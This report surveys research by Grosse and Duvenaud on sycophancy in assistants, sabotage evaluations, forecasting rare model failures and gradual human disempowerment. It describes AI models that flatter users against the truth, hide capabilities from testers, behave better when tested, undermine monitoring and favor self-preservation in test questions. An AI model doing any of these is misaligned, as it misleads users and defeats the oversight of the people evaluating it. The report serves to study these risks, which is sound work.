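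Grosse's aims have moved closer to alignment. On his homepage, he asks how to find the training examples responsible for a surprising behavior, so that researchers can investigate the mechanism. He also asks how to assure the safety of systems capable of strategic deception, how to get reliable information from models that people do not fully trust, and how to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. On his MATS mentoring page, he offers projects on improving attribution and on using it to study out-of-context reasoning and emergent misalignment. In out-of-context reasoning, a model draws on facts from its training that the prompt does not mention. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

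*Concept Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) applied influence scores to emergent misalignment, a much easier setting for the method than pretraining because the datasets are small enough to check the ranking by retraining. Kowal and colleagues ranked examples in datasets of bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions and faulty math solutions, fine-tuned models again on filtered data, and measured how evil or sycophantic the resulting models were. Examples of the same kind were not equally harmful, so removing a whole category also removes its less harmful examples.

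*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that training on examples with high influence scores produced more misalignment, and training on those with low scores produced less. The most influential examples differed from one model to another. Scores were somewhat higher for advice that was more wrong and more assertive, but choosing examples by those two qualities changed the models less than choosing them by influence. No other property of the text explained the ranking, so it remained unclear why the high-scoring examples did more damage.

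## Duvenaud's work at Anthropic on human feedback and sabotage evaluations

Fine-tuning data often comes from people's judgments of a model's answers, and people can reward the wrong thing. In October 2023, four months after Duvenaud joined Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied one such problem in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The paper's contributions section credits Duvenaud only with feedback on the draft. His own team, Alignment Evaluations, faced the related problem of whether the people supervising a model can tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

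### Sycophancy in five assistants

Many companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback to turn a language model into an assistant. Crowdworkers compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the preference model, to predict those choices and score any answer. They then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. If the crowdworkers prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to give agreeable answers.

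Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants then in use: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2 70B. In one task, the assistants commented on math solutions, arguments and poems. Their comments were usually more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it than when the user made no such remark about the same text. They were more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

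Another task tested whether the assistants would stick to a correct answer. After an assistant answered a factual or mathematical question, the user expressed doubt without giving a reason. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one, even after rating their confidence in the first answer as high.

When the user suggested a wrong answer in advance while admitting to being unsure of it, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4. In the last task, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often analysed the poem as that poet's work, even though Sharma and colleagues used 15 poems that every assistant could attribute correctly when asked directly.

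Some of this behavior is defensible. A user's doubt is some evidence, though weak, that an answer is wrong, so it makes sense to check again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to say how much an assistant should defer to users. The poem test avoids this difficulty because the assistant could name the right poet and the user had given no argument for the wrong one.

### What the raters rewarded

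To find out whether human ratings were to blame, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

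Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of that feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much the raters cared about the feature. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. If the two answers differ in only one feature and its α is 0.24, raters choose the answer with more of it 56% of the time instead of 50%.

That is about the largest effect of any single feature. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of the raters' choices, though its rank depended on the analysis setup. Raters also favored truthful answers. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data, so its 23 features capture most of what a much larger network could learn from these ratings.

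Even a shift of six percentage points can matter, because training applies the same preference repeatedly. To test whether the preference model used to train Claude 2 favored flattery over truth, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies to a user who believed each one. Some replies corrected the user briefly, some added an explanation, and some agreed persuasively. The model scored the agreeable reply above the brief correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers, since the brief corrections gave no reasons. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply scored higher 45% of the time.

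These agreeable replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. The 45% therefore applies more to a capable model geared toward pleasing users than to an ordinary one. Crowdworkers who judged the same kind of pairs without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The evidence on training was mixed. Feedback and poem sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but both were present when it began, so earlier training must have contributed. When the researchers had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy fell. In a harder test, the preference model chose among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A selector that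 chose a truthful answer whenever one was available still picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. So in roughly half of these cases, the preference model picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

If raters reward agreement, more ratings from the same kind of raters will not fix the problem, and the errors will be worst on the questions where people most need help. Sharma and colleagues concluded that developers need supervision methods that go beyond unaided non-expert judgment.

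### Sycophancy in 2025 and 2026

Later research has supported part of this account. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of openly available models from five families, from the end of pretraining to release. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every version trained further. When the objection named a different answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

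This puts the cause after pretraining, but that stage includes training on example conversations as well as on ratings, so it does not show that the raters are the cause. An earlier Anthropic study from 2022, co-authored by Grosse, found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer. Yao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sycophancy with different origins, which may be why earlier studies disagreed about its cause.

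Other researchers also doubt that sycophancy is a single tendency. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed types across 948 situations where a user applied social pressure. A classifier given only the model's text could barely tell the types apart, with 57.8% accuracy, but they were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity from the 14th layer onward. Training that reduces one type might therefore leave the others in place, and this might not be noticeable from the output.

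Newer tests cover behavior that the 2023 study did not. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), *SYCON Bench* measures how quickly a model changes its position under sustained pressure over several turns, and *ELEPHANT* tests for excessive support of the user's self-image. A March 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), reports that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. An April 2026 paper in *Nature*, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy.

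It is hard to say whether the newest assistants are more or less sycophantic than those of 2023. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) counted five ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that researchers had not checked whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Figures such as the 98% for Claude 1.3 cannot be compared with scores from a different test. Anthropic now examines its models for sycophancy before release. Its alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.5 covered both sycophancy and the model's capability for sabotage.

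### The promise the evaluations had to support

The Alignment Evaluations team worked on a commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original September 2023 policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. In that version, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

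The policy depended on tests to show which level a model had reached. A low score can mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers failed to bring it out. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, though it thought the resulting risk was low.

Duvenaud's team also had to provide evidence that the model had not interfered with the test or held back on purpose. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Safeguarding the future*, he described the task as showing that the models could not have disrupted evaluations or other operations. He added that most people were fairly sure the models of the time posed no serious concern, but that it is hard to produce definitive evidence that something is impossible.

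### From narrow skills to whole tasks

Duvenaud told Filan that the team began with narrow tests of single skills. One problem was that nobody knew how hard to make them. For example, whether copies of a model can coordinate without communicating depends almost entirely on how much context they share, and ranges from practically impossible with none to trivial with a lot. The testers could get nearly any result they liked by adjusting the set-up.

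The scores were also not enough to argue that a model was safe. Suppose a model needs four skills to cause some harm and testers have measured its level in each. To conclude that it cannot cause the harm, they must assume they know every route to it and how much of each skill the route takes. Duvenaud compared this to claiming that robbing a bank requires level four lockpicking and level five social engineering, when a robber may find a way in that needs neither.

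So the team turned to testing entire tasks, with human or automated oversight built in. They now tested whether a model could cause harm in realistic work while being checked, rather than whether it had a particular skill. These tests make fewer assumptions about how things might go wrong, since the model is free to find its own approach. They also cost more, and the results are harder to explain, because a model may fail either because it lacks skill or because the oversight is good.

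The team tried between five and ten designs and settled on four evaluations. These measured a model's ability to steer people toward bad decisions, put flaws into software, hide dangerous capabilities from testers and undermine the monitoring of other models. The team tested Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that current models posed little risk under basic oversight.

Duvenaud told Filan that most of the evidence that people need not worry about those models came from the public's long experience of using them, and that the evaluations added a little more. He also said the level of oversight was the part of the design most likely to last. As models improve, the same evaluation can show how much checking a given model requires, so the team did not expect a single failed test to make the evaluations obsolete.

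That strength is also a weakness, because the result holds only if people provide the oversight that the test assumed. Duvenaud said he was unsure how a developer could guarantee that its customers would. People also check less reliably as the amount of material grows, until they have to trust the model. Sharma's crowdworkers had a similar problem when the misconceptions became too hard for them to judge.

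By October 2025, when he gave a public lecture in Toronto, Duvenaud was more critical of the general approach. According to the abstract of *The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals* (University of Toronto, 2025), the prevailing plan for avoiding disasters is mostly to test models in controlled conditions, and this plan has obvious problems, both technical and in scope.

### Why the size of a test matters

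One technical problem is that a model in wide use answers far more requests than any test contains. Duvenaud told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that he was pleasantly surprised his team had found any answer to this problem.

Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 0.3%. At the usual 95% confidence, the testers can therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.3%, but not lower ones. A rate just under that bound would still produce about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

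Lower failure rates are even harder to detect. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, but it would fail about 100 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Even that bound is not very reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic.

This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that every trial carries the same risk. In practice, the risk varies widely between requests, and researchers can make use of that variation.

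### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which Grosse co-authored, estimates the risk of a large deployment from a small test. An ordinary test runs each request once and records whether the model misbehaved. The paper instead estimates each request's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. Two requests that the model refuses on the first try may have probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, a difference that a count of failures misses.

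The method concentrates on the riskiest requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. For a test of 1,000 requests, Q(1,000) is roughly the highest value seen, and Q(100,000) is roughly the highest value to expect in a deployment a hundred times as large. Jones and colleagues found that Q(n) grows in a regular way as n increases:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵈ

C and d are positive constants that depend on the model and the behavior. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It applies when the tail of the distribution has a common shape named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. To find the constants, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity and fit a straight line. They then extend the line to make the forecast.

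For example, suppose that the one-in-100 request has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 request has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies it by two thirds. The next values are 2.67, 1.78 and 1.19. The forecast probabilities are therefore about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests, 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000 and 6.5% for the riskiest of a million. A test that ran each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have found nothing.

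A deployment can be risky even if no single request is. The probability of at least one failure over n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 requests each have a probability of one in 100,000, this comes to about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the results for much larger sets, which they also measured. They compared these forecasts with those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

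| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Probability of at least one failure, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. But 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average. The direction of the errors also matters, because forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell curve's were too low 72% of the time.

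Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which can be calculated in a single run of the model, but real failures can take many forms. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled actual answers and looked for harmful content. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average. In another set of experiments, the model played assistants with 100,000 different job descriptions and answered multiple-choice questions, in which some options offered it more power or protection from being switched off. The average error there was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it can respond freely.

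The largest deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas Jones and colleagues put the real volume at billions of requests a day. They argue that reaching that volume takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That is plausible, but nobody has measured whether the line stays straight that far, and a fit to ten points is sensitive to which requests were in the test.

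The more serious limit is that the method assumes the requests a model receives in use will resemble those in the test. Attackers adapt to a model's defenses, and customers find new uses for it. The assumption would also fail if a model could recognise a test and behave better during it, which Duvenaud's team had to rule out. The forecasts are therefore better suited to assessing rare accidents and misuse than sabotage, which has to be assessed with other evidence.

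### How Anthropic reports the risk now

Anthropic has since moved from separate evaluations toward long written arguments about whether a model could do serious harm on its own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October as practice for obligations that the RSP might later impose. They judged the risk from the models deployed that summer to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems.

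The RSP already required an explicit argument of this kind once a model reached a certain level of skill at AI research. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model anyway, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5. One of the report's main claims is that Opus 4.6 could not undermine its own alignment assessment. Duvenaud's team had started with the question of whether a model could do this, which is now one step in a larger argument.

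Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the RSP with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the combined risk from all the company's deployed models. It also has rules for outside review, and an April revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request such a review and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the criticism that the new version gave up the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that risks were under control. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which is a weaker promise than the original. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed several times since and had reached version 3.4 by July.

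The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, listed sabotage as the leading threat from models acting on their own. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had changed the heading to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and set out its argument in eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern how much harm known faults could do, how likely a severe fault is to have gone unnoticed, and whether monitoring would catch the results. Anthropic also listed ways the argument could be wrong. The models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, or more often aware that they are being tested, and relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

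Anthropic's stated level of risk has risen over the year. In April it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. On 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in its 22 September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which refers readers to the August report for the reasoning.

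Outsiders broadly accept the rating but dispute how Anthropic reaches it. METR questioned the method of the August report but affirmed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's October commentary. In November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed with a "low" rating for the next model too, but complained that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic now publishes a system card with each release and a Risk Report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an October account of smaller incidents found during testing and internal use.

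## The return to Toronto and the argument for gradual disempowerment

When Duvenaud left Anthropic in October 2024, he turned to the question of what would happen to people if the AI companies succeeded. He told Filan that week that he had tenure and some reputation, and wanted to use them on problems that nobody else had an incentive to study. Anthropic's alignment research had been small and experimental a year and a half earlier, but by the time he left, many people with good judgment and technical skill were working on it. He still considered technical alignment badly neglected in absolute terms, but he thought the question of what to do after building AGI was much more neglected. The researcher Andrew Critch had recently made a similar point in an essay.

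Duvenaud had been asking safety researchers for years what they planned to do if they solved alignment, built very capable AGI and avoided any catastrophe. People would then presumably lose their jobs and live in a civilization that did not need them. He compared them to residents of an old folks' home. The residents are happy enough and nobody wishes them harm, but they use resources that the rest of the economy has an incentive to take.

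Duvenaud's work on the sabotage evaluations had also shown him that the companies' safety policies cover few of the harms he had in mind, which included job losses, changes in how people relate to each other and increased surveillance. He told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that most companies have made no commitment to prevent such changes if they happen gradually and legally. He added that it was unclear how a company could prevent them, but that few people appreciate how narrow the formal safety efforts are compared with the changes the companies themselves expect. In a longer interview in August 2025 with Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of AI girlfriends and boyfriends. He said no single company can settle what those do to society, though companies can publish data on how people use their models.

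Tenure mattered because the subject was outside Duvenaud's field. He calls himself an amateur in history, economics and sociology, and said he hoped his attempt would provoke the experts into doing better. Many of the Toronto colleagues and students who shared his expectations about AGI had left for AI companies, and he found that most of the academics who remained were dismissive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out the argument in full three months after Duvenaud returned to Toronto. Jan Kulveit, of Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas led the work, with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and Duvenaud as co-authors. Duvenaud credits Kulveit with developing the part about culture. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave a shorter version at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year. Duvenaud also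 wrote an article for *The Guardian*. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises it as a warning that AI could quietly outcompete people throughout society while AI companies concentrate on preventing rogue takeovers.

### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states currently produce results that people mostly want. Kulveit and colleagues call such systems aligned, applying the word to whole institutions as well as to AI. They claim that certain mechanisms keep these institutions roughly in line with what people want, though not that the institutions are just or satisfy everyone. They also claim that nothing guarantees these mechanisms will last.

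Some of the mechanisms are explicit, such as voting, going on strike or refusing to buy a product. Others are implicit. An institution that needs human work and thought has to keep people alive, reasonably capable and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind may matter more. It is also easier to overlook, since no society has ever been without it.

The next premise is that AI can weaken both kinds of influence by replacing people. A strike does not threaten an employer who has machines to do the job, and a government with automated tax revenue and an automated army has less reason to care whether its citizens cooperate. AI could also strengthen existing bad incentives. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know it is poor, but producers make it anyway because better videos get fewer views, and giving each of them a perfectly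 obedient AI would only help them make more of it.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one tends to spread to the others. In their view, if all three drift away from what people want, people will eventually be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe, even if it happens slowly.

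For this to happen, people and organisations only have to follow their own incentives. It doesn't require an AI that disobeys its owner or a sudden jump in what AI can do. Many institutions in history have taken people's property, removed their rights or murdered them, but those regimes still depended on people and could collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs.

The argument therefore relies heavily on the historical claim that dependence explains decent treatment better than law, habit or moral belief does. Duvenaud says Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because having free people who own property was the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. The paper supports the claim with historical examples and established theories of the state. These make it plausible, but the examples do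 not show how much of the decent treatment would survive if the dependence ended.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for more than a century roughly 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labor. On these figures, the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. You can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and you have money to spend because you do work that others want. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their wages, and with them most of their say in what the economy produces.

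Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that the machines could not do. A person using a calculator still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI could do both the calculation and the thinking behind it, which would leave people no harder work to move on to.

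Economists often reply that the amount of work is not fixed. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a person and a machine can both gain from trade even if the machine is better at everything, because a machine busy with one task cannot do another. Duvenaud accepts the principle but says that employing people has costs of its own. Few employers would hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if it were legal, because children are unreliable and need supervision. Wiblin added that machines might eventually do any job for less than it costs to feed a person, in which case comparative advantage would still produce a wage, but one too low to live on.

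Competition would push firms toward AI even if their managers preferred to employ people. Training a human expert takes years, whereas copying a trained AI system takes only computing power. Employers also have to pay people a minimum wage and make social contributions for them, and they pay nothing comparable for software. Firms and students also stop investing in skills they think machines will soon have, which makes replacing people more attractive.

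Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may become richer through investments or government payments, but their share of the economy and of its decisions shrinks toward nothing, and most economic activity ends up serving AI activity. In the absolute case, people cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop producing for such a small market.

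Duvenaud expects the early years to look very good for the average person, as services improve and nearly everything gets cheaper. He expects the danger to come later, once the economy has doubled enough times for some basic resource to become scarce again. In a simplified model in the paper, based on work by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, rising wages would not be evidence against the argument, and the argument would be hard to test early, when a test would be most useful.

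### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues borrow from the study of cultural evolution and treat beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that used them. Harmful ideas spread too, but the worst tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined, which roughly limited the damage.

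AI could remove that limit, since it can create, transmit and consume culture. Ideas could then spread because AI systems reproduce them easily, whether or not the ideas benefit people. The paper's early example is Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, would then act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. People also chose to post and publish the conversations, so human interest still played a large part in what spread.

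Another concern is that societies would have less time to adapt to AI than they had with email spam and online propaganda, which they learned to cope with slowly and painfully. AI could test enormous numbers of messages to find those that best exploit people's psychological weaknesses, much as recommendation algorithms already make content more addictive. People will also have good reasons to welcome AI into their lives, because it can offer more patience and affection than most of them can easily get from others.

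Duvenaud's own example comes from August 2025, when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o as it released GPT-5. So many users had become attached to the older model that the company could not ignore their protests. The case shows that people will campaign for resources to go to an AI, even one that its developer meant to drop. Duvenaud conceded that this was not itself disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted, but he worries about what such pressures will select for once people make fewer of the decisions.

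In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but live within states that other cultures dominate. In the extreme outcome, an ideology hostile to people could last indefinitely, because it would no longer need human followers.

The argument about culture is the least developed, and it depends partly on the economic argument. Duvenaud agrees that as long as people have money, someone will find it profitable to make culture they like. But he expects that market to become a very small niche beside a much larger exchange among machines, and whether it survives depends on whether people keep their property.

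### The state

Governments have long needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began educating its people in the 1700s. Armies of musketeers had become more effective than knights and poorly armed peasants, and they required a more educated population. The elites disliked the change, but competition with other states forced it on them. Duvenaud thinks the same process could run in reverse once states no longer need their citizens.

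The clearest existing parallel is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing its people. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less need to listen to anyone else. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where members of the privileged class live well but have little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democratic government could commit to sharing the oil wealth. The comparison supports the claim that revenue from outside the population weakens people's influence over the state. It also shows that good institutions can withstand this for decades, so their condition at the start matters a great deal.

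AI could also replace the people who enforce a government's orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that badly mistreats the population it recruits from risks losing its army. Duvenaud points out that if someone announces a coup on the radio today, people can phone soldiers they know to check whether it is true. If a few administrators control an army of robots, neither the public nor the government can easily tell who is in charge.

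Courts and legislatures might change less visibly. Officials could use AI to draft laws, interpret them and decide cases, until citizens could not understand the rules without AI help. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems both to advise them and to carry out their decisions.

Duvenaud also argues that governments would have a reason to restrict freedoms on purpose. If most people live on a universal basic income, the main way to get more money is to lobby for it, and they will have plenty of time to do so. Governments would face constant agitation and would no longer need people to move about freely and go to work. Wiblin doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force leaders to take away political rights, especially from a population that still had wealth and wanted to defend itself. Duvenaud replied that leaders might indeed see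 the danger and coordinate in time. His claim that states would be able to neglect their citizens is stronger than his claim that competition would compel them to, since a rich and secure country could presumably leave its citizens' freedoms alone.

### How one loss leads to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions may not correct failing ones, because the connections between institutions carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. Governments regulate markets and public opinion influences governments, but companies can influence both. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers with AI could likewise lobby against rules that would slow it down and pay for a more favorable public image, then use the extra profit to do more of both. Most of the largest social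 media sites already belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI.

Using one institution to repair another can also leave people more vulnerable. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax AI profits to pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but people would lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the state would gain the power to cut off their income. Similarly, if the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains control over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct power would instead let whoever influences the culture influence the state.

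These institutions would also all come under the same pressure at once. Companies, governments and individuals would each find AI more useful than people for many purposes, so there may be no unaffected institution to restrain the others.

### Why the loss might be permanent

People have recovered from bad governments and economic disasters by voting, revolting or withholding their labor. Gradual disempowerment would take away their ability to do so. Kulveit and colleagues add that a society could then function indefinitely while serving people badly, because it would no longer collapse if they stopped contributing.

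Anyone who tries to stop the process alone is likely to fall behind. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to firms that do not, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may become weaker than its neighbors. Even if everyone sees the problem, they may fail to act together. Duvenaud gives the example of the heads of AI companies, several of whom accepted that AI could be an existential risk and responded by founding competing companies.

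It may also be hard to tell when to act. Duvenaud compares people to a turkey whose farmer feeds it every day. Each meal looks like evidence that the farmer cares about the turkey, but the farmer is fattening it to eat. People who use AI to make better decisions and people who are losing the ability to decide for themselves might look much the same for years.

Duvenaud describes a race between two trends. People have a lot of influence now but coordinate poorly on a global scale. AI should make coordination easier, for example by enforcing agreements that nobody trusts others to keep, but people will be losing influence in the meantime. If they still have enough influence when reliable coordination becomes possible, they can help decide what it protects.

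The argument that disempowerment would be permanent depends on the assumption that AI replaces people almost completely. Duvenaud said he would not be very afraid of a government run by machines if people were still indispensable in some important role. He also expects events to move faster at some point. He thinks the most likely future is partial disempowerment followed by a coup or a takeover by misaligned AI, which people would by then be less able to resist. He put the chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but that estimate includes all of these routes and rests on intuitions he called weak.

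### If people own the AI systems

The obvious objection is that people will own AI. Filan raised this with Duvenaud in 2024, saying that if something bad seemed about to happen, he would tell his AI to prevent it.

Duvenaud compared people in that position to monkeys with animal-rights activists on their side. He supposed that the activists were perfectly aligned, meaning the monkeys would approve of every decision if they could understand it. Real activists have won parks and legal protections for animals, but they tend not to be very powerful, and their power does not grow as that of corporations and states does. Their job also gets harder as land becomes scarce, because they have to stop people from building homes for their children in the monkeys' park. In the same way, AI systems that spend their effort looking after people would gradually lose ground to those devoted to growth.

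Filan replied that if every AI were aligned, the world would be more like one in which every human was an animal-rights activist. That is a good answer to the analogy as Duvenaud first stated it, since nobody would then want to build on the park. Duvenaud responded that people would still be in an unstable position. If caring for them slowed growth and political conditions turned against them, they could not strike, organise or stage a coup to recover. He compared this to a forest beside a growing city. The forest survives if the city becomes rich and organised enough to protect it before the suburbs cover it.

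The analogy also leaves out the advantages people begin with, since monkeys never owned the city or wrote its laws. Duvenaud's comparison with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution is more useful. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what the new entrepreneurs were doing, but they mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. As Duvenaud understood it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. Similarly, he noted, ordinary investors in 2025 could not directly buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, which were still private.

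He also doubts that people will be able to keep AI systems that truly act for them. A government would be unlikely to allow its citizens an AI that is good at organising protests against it, so the public may get restricted versions while the state has one that follows every order. AI systems could eventually acquire legal rights and property of their own, with the support of people who have grown attached to them. People might also lose property they already own. He pointed out that some people already defend property taxes because the taxes push older owners out of large houses to make room for families.

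Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small share of the economy's income forever, and that truly aligned AI advisers were the best reason for hope. He argues that ownership would be fragile once owners contributed nothing and understood little of what they owned.

Someone can grow richer and still lose influence. To illustrate with numbers invented for this report, suppose two holdings each start with a value of 1. People live on the returns from one, which grows at 3% a year. AI-run businesses reinvest all the returns from the other, which grows at 6%.

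| Years | Slower holding | Faster holding | Slower holding's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 25 | 2.09 | 4.29 | 33% |
| 50 | 4.38 | 18.42 | 19% |
| 100 | 19.22 | 339.30 | 5% |

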